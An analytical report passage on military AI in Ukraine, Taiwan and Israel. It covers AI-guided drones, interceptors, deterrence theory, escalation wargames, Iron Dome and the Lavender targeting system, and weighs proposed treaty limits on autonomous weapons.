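Fibre-optic cable is the closest substitute for AI guidance, since it cannot be jammed and gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Because Ukrainian forces can also buy AI modules through a government marketplace, this is strong evidence that cable often works well enough.

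A spool of cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag on trees or break. The pilot still has to steer all the way to the target, so a cable does not help a soldier who cannot fly well. A drone chasing another aircraft at high speed can hardly trail a cable.

Better radios solve part of the problem. Bondar reports that an early reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio failed in Ukraine because Russia jammed its fixed frequencies. The company's later model resists jamming. The V-BAT, another American reconnaissance drone, came to Ukraine with radios that hop between frequencies and transmit at higher power, and it later withstood seven powerful jammers at once in a test. Equipment of that quality is much harder to justify on a $400 drone that explodes on its first flight than on these aircraft, which return from their missions. Even the best radio also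 can't send a signal through a hill. Relay drones can carry the signal around one, but units do not always have them.

Ukraine could also fire more artillery. Jamming and fog do not stop an ordinary shell. Fedorov told Kramer that standard 155-millimetre shells were no longer needed because drones now make movement deadly across a zone wider than the shells' range of about 18 miles. He also said drones inflict about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. Kirichenko put their share of battlefield casualties in 2025 at 70 to 80 percent.

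Fedorov has a stake in showing that drones work. He had moved the weapons budget from other arms to drones, and experienced generals called his ideas naïve. His figure also covers all drones, most of which flew without AI guidance in the earlier years of the war. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while it was building nearly two million drones a year. The casualty figures are therefore good evidence of Ukraine's need for drones, but not of its need for AI.

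The same purchase shows that Ukraine kept fighting through 2024 with AI on about half a percent of its new drones, so it could evidently survive without the technology then. This is weaker evidence that it could do so in 2027, because Russia has had more time to spread its jammers and develop guidance of its own.

The last substitute is more and better pilots. If all of Ukraine's pilots were as good as its best, they would hit two or three times as often as ordinary pilots do now, about half of what guidance offers. But pilots need many hours of flying to become skilled, Russia tries to kill them, and Ukraine is short of soldiers for every other job too.

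### Interceptor drones

Attack drones protect Ukrainians indirectly by holding back the Russian army, while interceptors protect them directly by shooting down incoming drones. Russia sends large numbers of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, against Ukrainian cities and power stations. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025.

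The share of drones that Ukraine stopped then rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). Cheap interceptor drones were one reason, although other defences still accounted for about 70 percent of the aerial targets destroyed at the end of winter, according to an air force estimate reported in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

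Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) count about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July in *A war of drones*, and show a widening gap between launches and interceptions. By late September, Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of the jet-powered drones (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In the last full week of November, it stopped 77 percent of them and 91 percent of the slower drones, according to military figures reported by Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

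It is hard to say how much of this AI achieved. The first interceptors had human pilots. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, reported in June that AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. Harasym and colleagues counted more than 3,500 destroyed by interceptors of all kinds by May. Human-piloted drones must have made nearly all of the early interceptions, although software may have helped some of them in the last few seconds of flight.

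AI should matter more against jets, because they leave a pilot so little time. A jet Shahed flying at 550 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres a second. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a combat test in the Kharkiv region in which the operator selected a Shahed with one click, and the interceptor flew towards it, recognised it and destroyed it. Fedorov said that the system automated 95 percent of the process. That figure does not measure how often the system succeeds.

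Vivdych's figures allow a rough estimate of the most that AI could have added during the autumn. About 255 jet drones got past the defences in that November week. If Ukraine had still been stopping only 55 percent, about 500 would have got through, so the improvement since September stopped around 250 that week. Faster interceptors, more crews, fighter aircraft and missiles all contributed along with AI, and the official figures do not separate their effects.

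AI-guided interceptors do little against Russia's most dangerous weapons. Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Interceptor drones are too slow and too light to stop these missiles, as The Kyiv Independent noted, and cloudy weather hampers defences that depend on seeing the target. More air-defence missiles from Ukraine's allies would save more lives from these attacks than any drone software now in use.

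### Russia's AI-guided drones and the attacks on Kherson

Russia could still use AI-guided drones if Ukraine gave them up. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025. This light attack drone homes in on a target that its operator has chosen, much like Ukraine's guided drones.

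Russia has also used a drone that partly chose its own target. On 6 July 2026, the drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to go to that station, and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

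Ukrainian investigators found no antenna on the drones they examined, but they did find a small Nvidia computer. They said they could read the code listing the objects the drones had been trained to attack. The investigators belong to one side in the war, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. The software was only part of the cause, since people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

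In Kherson, Russian drone crews have killed many more civilians without needing AI. The city lies on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, and Russian forces hold the opposite bank. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone crews had been attacking civilians in and around Kherson since July 2024, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds. The crews watched people on live video and dropped explosives on them as they walked, cycled or drove. They also struck ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity.

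These attacks show the danger to people who live within range of an army that is willing to hunt them. The residents needed a way to stop the drones, and a rule about autonomy would have helped them little, because a person chose each victim and existing law already forbade the attacks.

Jamming is one such defence, but it is becoming less useful because it doesn't stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or have already locked on to a target. The defender has to destroy these drones, often within seconds. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1, told Bondar that it hopes to build small "sentry" drones to do this. They would watch the sky above a trench, launch on their own when an FPV drone approached, and ram it or explode beside it.

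The same idea could protect a street in Kherson, but the sentry would be an autonomous weapon working among civilians. Any treaty exception for city air defence should therefore cover small drones as well as large missile defences.

Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that an enemy's violations do not change a state's obligations under the law of war, so Russia's conduct does not free Ukraine from its own. Ukraine can accept that and still want AI guidance, because a drone that keeps following a military truck despite jamming does not necessarily break any rule.

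### Mistakes, friendly fire and the spread of the technology

Software that recognises an object cannot always determine whether attacking it is lawful. Bondar describes a Ukrainian module that can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. Identifying a minivan does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. The software can also confuse Ukrainian and Russian tanks, because both armies use the same types of Soviet-designed vehicles. Decoys, camouflage, fog and crowded streets cause further errors.

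With terminal guidance, the pilot is supposed to settle these questions before locking on. A drone that finds its own targets has to rely on its training. The defence ministry reports that its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in the military's video streams. The ministry does not say how often the software marks something harmless as a target, the figure that matters most to civilians and to nearby Ukrainian soldiers in similar vehicles.

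Terminal guidance creates its own danger because nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view after jamming has cut the link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Bondar reports that some systems can now lock on from two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres per hour, that flight would take over a minute. Locking on earlier defeats more jammers but leaves more time for the scene to change.

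Guidance reduces the number of misses. On Bondar's figures, an ordinary pilot misses four to nine times for every hit, while guided drones average less than one miss per hit. Some of the drones that miss fall in empty fields, but near a village they could hurt people. Guidance also helps against jamming by Ukraine's own side. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that this jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, but a drone that has already locked on can continue to its target.

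Designs and data are spreading too. Bondar found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Ukraine also shares its data on purpose. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train their models on one government platform, and another holds five million labelled images from the battlefield. The Insider quotes Fedorov saying that foreign partners can train AI models on real data from the war. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes an offer of the technology to Britain.

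The images include infantry as well as tanks, so a leaked model could help someone build a weapon that targets people. Ukraine's caution may not prevent much, because the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers, and many developers start from free software. Limits on Ukraine alone would do little to slow Russia, which already has its own versions. Controls that also applied to chip makers and resellers might slow smaller armies and armed groups.

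### What Ukraine would find hardest to replace

Of the AI systems in wide use, navigation on long-range drones would be the hardest to replace. These drones attack targets more than 1,000 kilometres away and must first cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide, where satellite navigation is unreliable. Software works out where the drone is by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) explains. The drones can't be guided by cable instead, because no cable reaches that far. Neither treaty text covers navigation software, but a ban on all military AI would.

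A ban that broad would also cover ePPO, a phone app with about 200,000 active users. People report drones and missiles they see, and the app's AI estimates where each one is heading, informs air-defence officers and warns users in its path. Asking Ukrainians to give up the app would be hard to justify.

For small attack drones, the second premise is partly true. Within the cable's range, a good pilot with a fibre-optic drone can do much of what an AI-guided drone does. Beyond that range, or with a pilot who has had only a day's training, no available alternative comes close to the estimated hit rates of AI-guided drones. Foreign export controls on the guidance modules or their chips could therefore seriously harm Ukraine, even though the proposed treaties would not.

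Nobody has shown that drones that choose their own targets would make Ukrainians safer. As minister, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that had them would be protected, according to razomua.media. Russia has also been testing them, and if both sides have them, possession alone cannot protect either. A more plausible benefit is that Ukraine would need fewer operators at the front.

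The Red Cross ban on targeting people would remove much of that benefit, because infantry make up much of a Russian assault. Ukraine could still attack them with piloted drones, so it would give up whatever extra protection it would get from drones that find and attack soldiers without human help. Ukraine is better placed than any other country to measure that difference, and a government that asks for an exemption on these grounds should publish an estimate.

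## Taiwan: whether arming prevents an attack or hastens one

China claims Taiwan, an island of 23 million people with its own government, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The two sides are not at war, so Taiwan has to judge military AI by whether it makes an invasion less likely, rather than by hit rates and intercepted drones, as Ukraine can. One influential body of theory implies that the technology could make an invasion more likely, at least while Taiwan is still building its new weapons.

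### Taiwan's plans and the Chinese forces they answer

In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) for 2026 to 2033. The budget would help pay for the "T-Dome", a layered air-defence network that would use AI to detect threats and speed up decisions (Focus Taiwan, 2025). The defence ministry also wants to replace analogue technology with AI-assisted command systems, and Taipei Times (2026) describes a plan to link units through militarised mobile devices. In March 2026 the ministry proposed buying more than 200,000 drones and over 1,000 uncrewed boats, according to Taiwan Security Monitor.

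Lai's opponents control the legislature and have approved the money only in parts. The figures below come from Focus Taiwan reports, including *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion*, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56bn spending cap* (2026) and *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026).

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
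| November 2025 | Lai proposes the special budget | NT$1.25 trillion over eight years |
| May 2026 | Legislature approves American weapons only | Up to NT$780 billion |
| August 2026 | Legislature passes the delayed 2026 budget | NT$63.4 billion for drones |
| August 2026 | Legislature passes a drone act | Up to NT$240 billion |
| September 2026 | Cabinet requests more drones and air defences | NT$145.7 billion |

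Breaking Defense's *Taiwan's parliament passes pared back supplementary defense budget* (2026) reports that the May law left out the Chiang Kung, a Taiwanese interceptor missile intended as the backbone of the T-Dome. The opposition said the government's plans were unclear and open to corruption, while Lai's party accused the opposition of helping China. The legislature must approve the drone money every year, and an analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *Taiwan's legislature approves $7.6 billion over six years in new drone funding* fears the uncertainty will hurt manufacturers.

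Janes put Taiwan's total defence spending for 2026 at NT$1.07 trillion. The cabinet had proposed about NT$647 billion for 2025, although that figure included fewer kinds of spending. Lai's plan had no detailed breakdown by type of weapon, so it is unclear how much of the money will go to AI.

China is also developing autonomous drone swarms, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study of Chinese military writing from 2020 to 2024. It could launch them from land, ships or aircraft, and might use them in a landing or a blockade. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, add that China has the world's largest navy and thousands of missiles that can reach the island. They also cite an estimate that its landing ships can carry only about 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,000 the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. Xi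 Jinping, China's leader, has told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, which is a target for readiness, not a date for an attack.

### How limits would reach Taiwan

Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and cannot join UN treaties. It could copy a treaty's rules into its own law, as it did in 2009 with two human rights covenants, but it would be restricting itself unilaterally. A treaty would affect Taiwan mainly through the countries that sell it weapons and parts. If the United States joined a treaty that banned some exports, Taiwan would lose those weapons without having a say, while China would keep making its own.

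The Missile Technology Control Regime, a Cold War agreement among supplier countries, has already restricted American exports of large drones, while China, which is not a member, has become a leading exporter. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, urged the United States to seek changes to the regime so that its partners could get the drones they need.

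Taiwan could protect itself from such limits by making more of its own drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell, also of CNAS, recommend this, but Taiwanese manufacturers still depend on American technology and pay high prices for parts made outside China. A treaty that bound Taiwan's suppliers could therefore restrict its domestic industry too. The United States is unlikely to accept one soon, since it has opposed binding rules in Geneva.

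### The case for arming

Taiwan does not have to defeat China's armed forces to prevent an invasion. It has to convince Beijing that a landing would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The strait is about 170 kilometres wide, few beaches suit a large landing, and ships are vulnerable while they cross. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose a defence in four zones:

1. Between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast, long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles attack the fleet.
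2. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, sea mines slow the landing craft while groups of 15 to 20 drones attack them.
3. Over the last 5 kilometres, which take the craft about ten minutes, soldiers fire small drones, rockets and missiles at targets they can see.
4. On the beach, mines and small drones keep the surviving troops from moving inland.

By their calculation, a salvo of 100 attack drones and 50 cruise missiles would damage about ten ships in the outer zone. The drones alone would hit only two or three, but they would help more by using up the fleet's interceptors so that more missiles get through. Damaging half of China's more than 140 major warships at this rate would take about 700 drones and 350 missiles, even if no ship were hit twice, so cheap drones do not remove the need for expensive missiles.

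AI matters most in the outer zone. Chinese jamming would probably cut communications and satellite navigation, so the weapons would have to navigate and find targets on their own. Pettyjohn and Campbell want them to attack any ship they meet. Such weapons would count as autonomous under both the Red Cross proposal and the Geneva draft, so a treaty could hurt Taiwan more than it would hurt Ukraine, whose pilots usually choose the target.

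The Red Cross proposal would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, and the strait is a busy shipping route. A drone that attacks any ship it finds could sink a neutral freighter or a fishing boat. Taiwan could reduce the danger by warning shipping to leave, confining the drones to fixed areas and programming them to recognise particular types of ship. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that underwater drones could do this by matching a ship's sound or magnetic signature. With these precautions, much of the plan might be legal under the Geneva draft. Neither text would normally restrict the weapons used in the last 5 kilometres, where a soldier would choose the target and software would only finish the attack.

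The idea of stopping a landing at sea is older than these drones. In 2009 the research organisation RAND proposed a defence in four rings based on missiles and mines. Autonomous drones would add many cheap weapons that keep working under jamming, but Taiwan does not have large numbers of them yet. It can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028.

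The 2024 CNAS study concluded that China was then better placed to benefit from drones than Taiwan or the United States, because it had a larger and more varied fleet. American drones would have to fly much further, which makes them more expensive. The study also concluded that drones work best alongside artillery and missiles and would not win the war alone. It drew on a comparison of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, data on international drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, and a tabletop exercise about an invasion of Taiwan. Because the exercise was designed to develop ways of using drones, it could not test whether having them would stop Beijing from attacking.

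According to Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's preparations have made a full invasion less appealing to Beijing than pressure short of war, such as sabotaging undersea cables. This gives some support to the case for arming. Anti-ship drones do little against that kind of pressure, but they still save many lives if they lead China to choose it over invasion.

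### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Defensive arms can alarm a rival even if nobody wants a war, because the rival cannot be sure of the other side's intentions.

In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two questions. The first is whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The second is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis judged this partly by whether a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own. If it can, defence has the advantage. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

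| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can tell the weapons apart** | Safest situation | States can arm without causing alarm, but aggression may pay |
| **Rivals cannot tell them apart** | Arming causes alarm, but states can still be secure | Most dangerous situation |

Water usually favours the defender, and drones that can sink landing craft add to that advantage. But drones can also help an attacker find Taiwan's mobile missile launchers or enforce a blockade. The answers to Jervis's questions differ from one weapon to another:

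| Taiwanese system | Can Beijing see that it is defensive? | Which side does it favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea drones and mines that work only near the coast | Yes, because they cannot reach China | Defender |
| Drone boats with a range of 750 km | Not reliably, because they could reach Chinese ports | Defender during a landing, attacker in a surprise raid |
| T-Dome interceptors | Mostly | Defender, until the attacker fires more missiles than they can stop |
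| Long-range autonomous strike drones | No | Often whoever strikes first |
| AI-assisted command | No, because the same software can direct either kind of operation | Either |

Pettyjohn and Campbell want drone boats with a range of about 750 kilometres, so that the boats can leave from Taiwan's east coast, where they are harder to find, and attack the fleet from several directions. They want attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres for similar reasons. Both ranges exceed the width of the strait. Taiwan could reassure China by choosing shorter ranges, but it would then have to launch from places that China could more easily watch and bomb.

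Autonomy can also reduce the temptation to strike first. A Chinese attack would probably begin by cutting Taiwan's networks and bombing its headquarters. If thousands of hidden drones could keep fighting without either, that opening attack would achieve less. Long-range strike weapons in a few known locations have the opposite effect, because each side may fear losing its own unless it fires early.

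Even a purely defensive weapon may not reassure Beijing. Jervis's model works best when both sides mainly want to keep what they have, but China wants control of Taiwan. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in 1999 that China could see defensive weapons as threatening because they might make Taiwan confident enough to declare formal independence. On this view, limiting the weapons' range would help less than credible assurances that Taiwan will not use its new security to change its legal status.

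### Why China might attack early

A weapon that would deter an attack once in place may encourage one before then. James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006 explained why attacking early can be rational. Two rivals could both gain from a peaceful settlement, since war destroys things they value. But a rival that is about to become much stronger cannot make a binding promise to respect the settlement afterwards, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

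Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 points and expects a war to do it 30 points of harm. If an invasion has a 60 percent chance of success, attacking is worth 60 minus 30, or 30. If Beijing values the present situation at 40, partly because it hopes for unification later, it will wait. New drones would cut the chance of success to 20 percent and make an attack worth minus 10, so Beijing would not attack once they were in place. But if the drones would also end its hope of unification and reduce the value of waiting to 20, attacking before they arrive, which is still worth 30, would be the better choice.

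The risk that arming hastens an attack is greatest when the shift in power is large, quick and visible. A nuclear weapon, which Taiwan once tried to develop and gave up, would have shifted power far more abruptly than drones that arrive in batches over several years. China can also respond with countermeasures instead of war. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) found that many Chinese military experts take the American version of the drone plan seriously. Their proposed responses include lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. The first two suggest an arms race, and the third would matter in a war that had already begun, so none of these proposals shows that China is planning to attack early.

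The timing is still worrying, because China wants to be ready to invade by 2027 and Taiwan wants to be producing drones on a large scale by 2028. If both were on schedule, China would be able to attack and would have a reason to do so before Taiwan had the drones. China's shortage of landing craft makes this less likely for now.

A temporary increase in danger could still be worth accepting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of invasion is 2 percent a year, and that drones would take three years to build and then reduce it to 1 percent. Over ten years, the finished drones would remove about seven percentage points of risk. The build-up would have to add more than 2.3 points a year to cancel that benefit, more than doubling the danger while it lasted. If the build-up took five years, one extra point a year would cancel the benefit. Taiwan's budget delays therefore leave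 it exposed for longer, though a slower build-up also gives China less reason to hurry.

### War games on AI and escalation

Besides the risk of a deliberate preventive attack, AI could help start a war that nobody chose. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported an early wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. The study suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. That matters more for the United States than for Taiwan, because putting American lives at risk shows commitment, while Taiwan's own people clearly have a stake in the outcome.

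Later games have had mixed results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in which the balance of AI capabilities between the rivals did not change how much escalation risk experienced players perceived. But players may misjudge the actual risk, for example by overlooking a danger that comes from machines reacting to each other.

Researchers at Stanford University's Hoover Institution have studied what happens when military AI fails. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) records a game, run from August 2023 to November 2024, in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool as a crisis over Taiwan grew worse. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese commander in a Hoover game in late 2025. His team could switch on an AI system that coordinated a Chinese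 fleet's defences and was 95 percent accurate in tests. The team required human approval before the system fired, but in the game it still malfunctioned, killed American sailors and brought China and the United States close to war.

The malfunction was scripted, so the game is not evidence of how often such systems fail. It does show that formally requiring human approval gives little protection if the software can fire without it. The accuracy figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a system that was right 95 percent of the time would make at least one mistake in 64 percent of encounters with 20 ships or aircraft, if its errors were independent. All the groups in Keating's game kept human approval switched on as the crisis worsened, which suggests that people may be more cautious with these systems than fears of automated war imply.

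The most troubling result is that a successful defence of Taiwan could lead China to use nuclear weapons. In a CSIS study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), the Chinese team faced defeat on Taiwan in twelve games and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven. Three of those seven ended in a global catastrophe after the American team attacked Chinese society with nuclear weapons. In two others, the Americans withdrew, leaving China with part of the island. According to the study, these results do not give the probability of nuclear use, partly because the games did not fully represent political leaders. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that a rapid American victory made possible by AI could put China under similar pressure. Taiwan's case for arming therefore depends on deterring an invasion, because defeating one could still end in disaster.

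### Limits that would cost Taiwan little

Some restrictions would reduce these dangers without weakening the defence against a landing. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy, so that a rival might recognise when an incident was an accident. Taiwan would probably not take part in such talks between Washington and Beijing, but the agreement would not require it to give up any weapons.

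Taiwan could also require a person to approve every attack until an invasion fleet had entered a declared zone near its coast. It would have to give local officers authority to switch weapons to autonomous attack, because jamming might cut them off from their superiors. Switching too early could alarm China, as the signalling in RAND's game suggests, so the zone would need to be close enough to shore that ordinary patrols did not enter it.

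A ban that still applied during an invasion would weaken Taiwan's defence much more. Once jamming had cut their links, drones that could not choose targets would be of little use in the outer zone, and Taiwan would have to rely there on mines and its limited stock of missiles. A supplier that asks Taiwan to accept such a ban should be prepared to deliver more of both before the drones would have been ready.

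## Israel: who counts as threatened, and who else bears the risk

Since October 2023 Israel has fought Iran, Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon, using automation to shoot down missiles and to help choose whom to bomb. These two uses test the fourth premise of the threatened state's argument, that the added danger to its people outweighs the harm a limit would prevent. Interceptors protect Israelis and endanger hardly anyone else, while targeting software may also protect Israelis but kills Palestinians when it makes mistakes.

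### Israel's legal position

In a May 2024 submission, which the UN General Assembly published with those of other states, Israel argued that existing law is enough to govern any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It said such weapons can serve humanitarian ends by helping armies obey the law, and it denied that the law requires human control over weapons. In Israel's view, human control may help an army comply with the law but is not an end in itself, and states should not base prohibitions on it.

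Israel is right that the main treaties on the conduct of war do not mention human control. But they require commanders to judge whether each attack is lawful, and the ICRC doubts that commanders can do this without strict limits on the weapon. Israel also argues that nobody can judge a weapon's legality from its capabilities alone, because much depends on where and how an army uses it. That is a good objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but it supports limits like those the ICRC proposes on where and when armies use these weapons and what they target.

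None of this depends on Israel being in danger, because existing law, if sufficient, would also be sufficient for a country without enemies. Israel describes the danger elsewhere. Edri (2025), head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told an International Atomic Energy Agency conference that Iran's goal of destroying Israel was "an operational plan", which included surrounding the country with terrorist proxies.

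In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Israel complained of "rogue states" and their proxies and praised the expert group's report on autonomous weapons as a milestone. The report treats human control and judgement as necessary for obeying the law but creates no separate duty of control, so Israel could accept this without abandoning its position. Israel also stressed that the report left open whether any future instrument would be binding.

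The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding rules at the November conference. Earlier that month, Israel and India cast the only two votes against a resolution on regional arms control, which 180 states supported, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Israel's reluctance to accept limits therefore goes beyond autonomous weapons.

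Israel also has a commercial interest, because its companies export such weapons, including the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. Both the Red Cross proposal and the Geneva draft would allow the Harpy within limits.

### Interceptors and the people they protect

Iron Dome is the lowest layer of Israel's air defences. Its radar tracks a rocket, and its computer calculates where the rocket will land. If that is a populated area, the system launches a missile that explodes close to the rocket. It does not fire at rockets heading for open ground. According to *The Israel–Iran War*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, the higher layers are David's Sling, which stops cruise missiles and medium-range rockets, and Arrow 2 and Arrow 3, which stop long-range ballistic missiles.

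The rates in the table come from Reuters' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles* (2026), the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, and Arab News' *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (2026).

| Period | Threat | Intercepted | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to May 2026 | Rockets from Hamas and Hezbollah, about 40,000 fired | 98–99% | Chairman of Iron Dome's maker |
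| June 2025 | Iranian ballistic missiles | 86% | Defence ministry |
| June 2025 | Iranian drones | Over 99% | Defence ministry |
| To 22 March 2026 | Iranian ballistic missiles, over 400 fired | About 92% | Israeli military |

All these figures come from Israel's government, its military or a state-owned company. The rate for rockets probably covers only those Iron Dome tried to stop, so it does not mean the system destroyed more than 39,000 rockets. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, said Israel had published too little data for a confident assessment (The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*).

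Even a high interception rate lets some missiles through. Israel did not intercept 14 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at it in June 2025, which helps explain the 28 civilian deaths reported in FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). In March 2026, missiles hit civilian areas in Arad and Dimona. Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* also describes Iran's heavy use of cluster warheads, which scatter many small bombs.

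The 2025 figures still suggest that interception saved many lives. If the missiles Israel stopped would have killed people at the same rate as those it missed, about 170 more civilians would have died. The true number could be higher, because defenders prioritize missiles heading for cities.

Little of this protection seems to depend on modern AI. Predicting where a rocket will land is mainly a physics problem, and Iron Dome entered service in 2011, before most of the recent advances in machine learning. Later upgrades may use AI, but the interception rates don't measure how much it has added. A ban on machine learning in weapons would probably leave most of the protection in place. A badly worded ban on autonomy could weaken it more, because there may be only seconds to launch an interceptor.

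Interceptors put people in other countries at some risk. The New Arab notes that debris from Iranian missiles intercepted by Israel has landed in Syria. Air defence can also make it easier to attack other countries, because people at home suffer less from retaliation. INSS links these defences to the success of Israel's offensive and its ability to fight on several fronts. That is a reason to watch how Israel uses its security, but it doesn't justify leaving Israeli cities undefended.

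### Lavender and the people it marked

Israel used software to recommend targets in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, is the fullest public account of this software. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software was trained on the characteristics of known members and identified people who resembled them. The army chose the score at which a person became a target, and lowering it produced more targets. At its peak, the list held as many as 37,000 people.

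The army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check would catch women listed by mistake, because the armed groups had no women in those roles, but it would miss male police officers and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

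If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking each name for 20 seconds would have taken one officer about 206 hours. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each name in 37 days. The army could probably have checked the names much more thoroughly, although some targets would have moved in the meantime.

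The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes two systems that worked alongside Lavender: Habsora, also called the Gospel, which recommended buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked man came home. He was easier to find there, but striking him at home often meant bombing his family. Abraham reports that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. It often used unguided bombs against low-ranking men to save expensive guided ones.

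The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Abraham responds by citing a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecture makes the denial hard to accept as it stands, but it does not confirm the 20-second checks or the error rate, which come from the officers' accounts.

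Later reporting supports parts of those accounts. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack, but said it had obeyed the law.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. On these figures, named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. The real share may be higher, because the database would not include unidentified fighters. The Israeli military disputed the figures.

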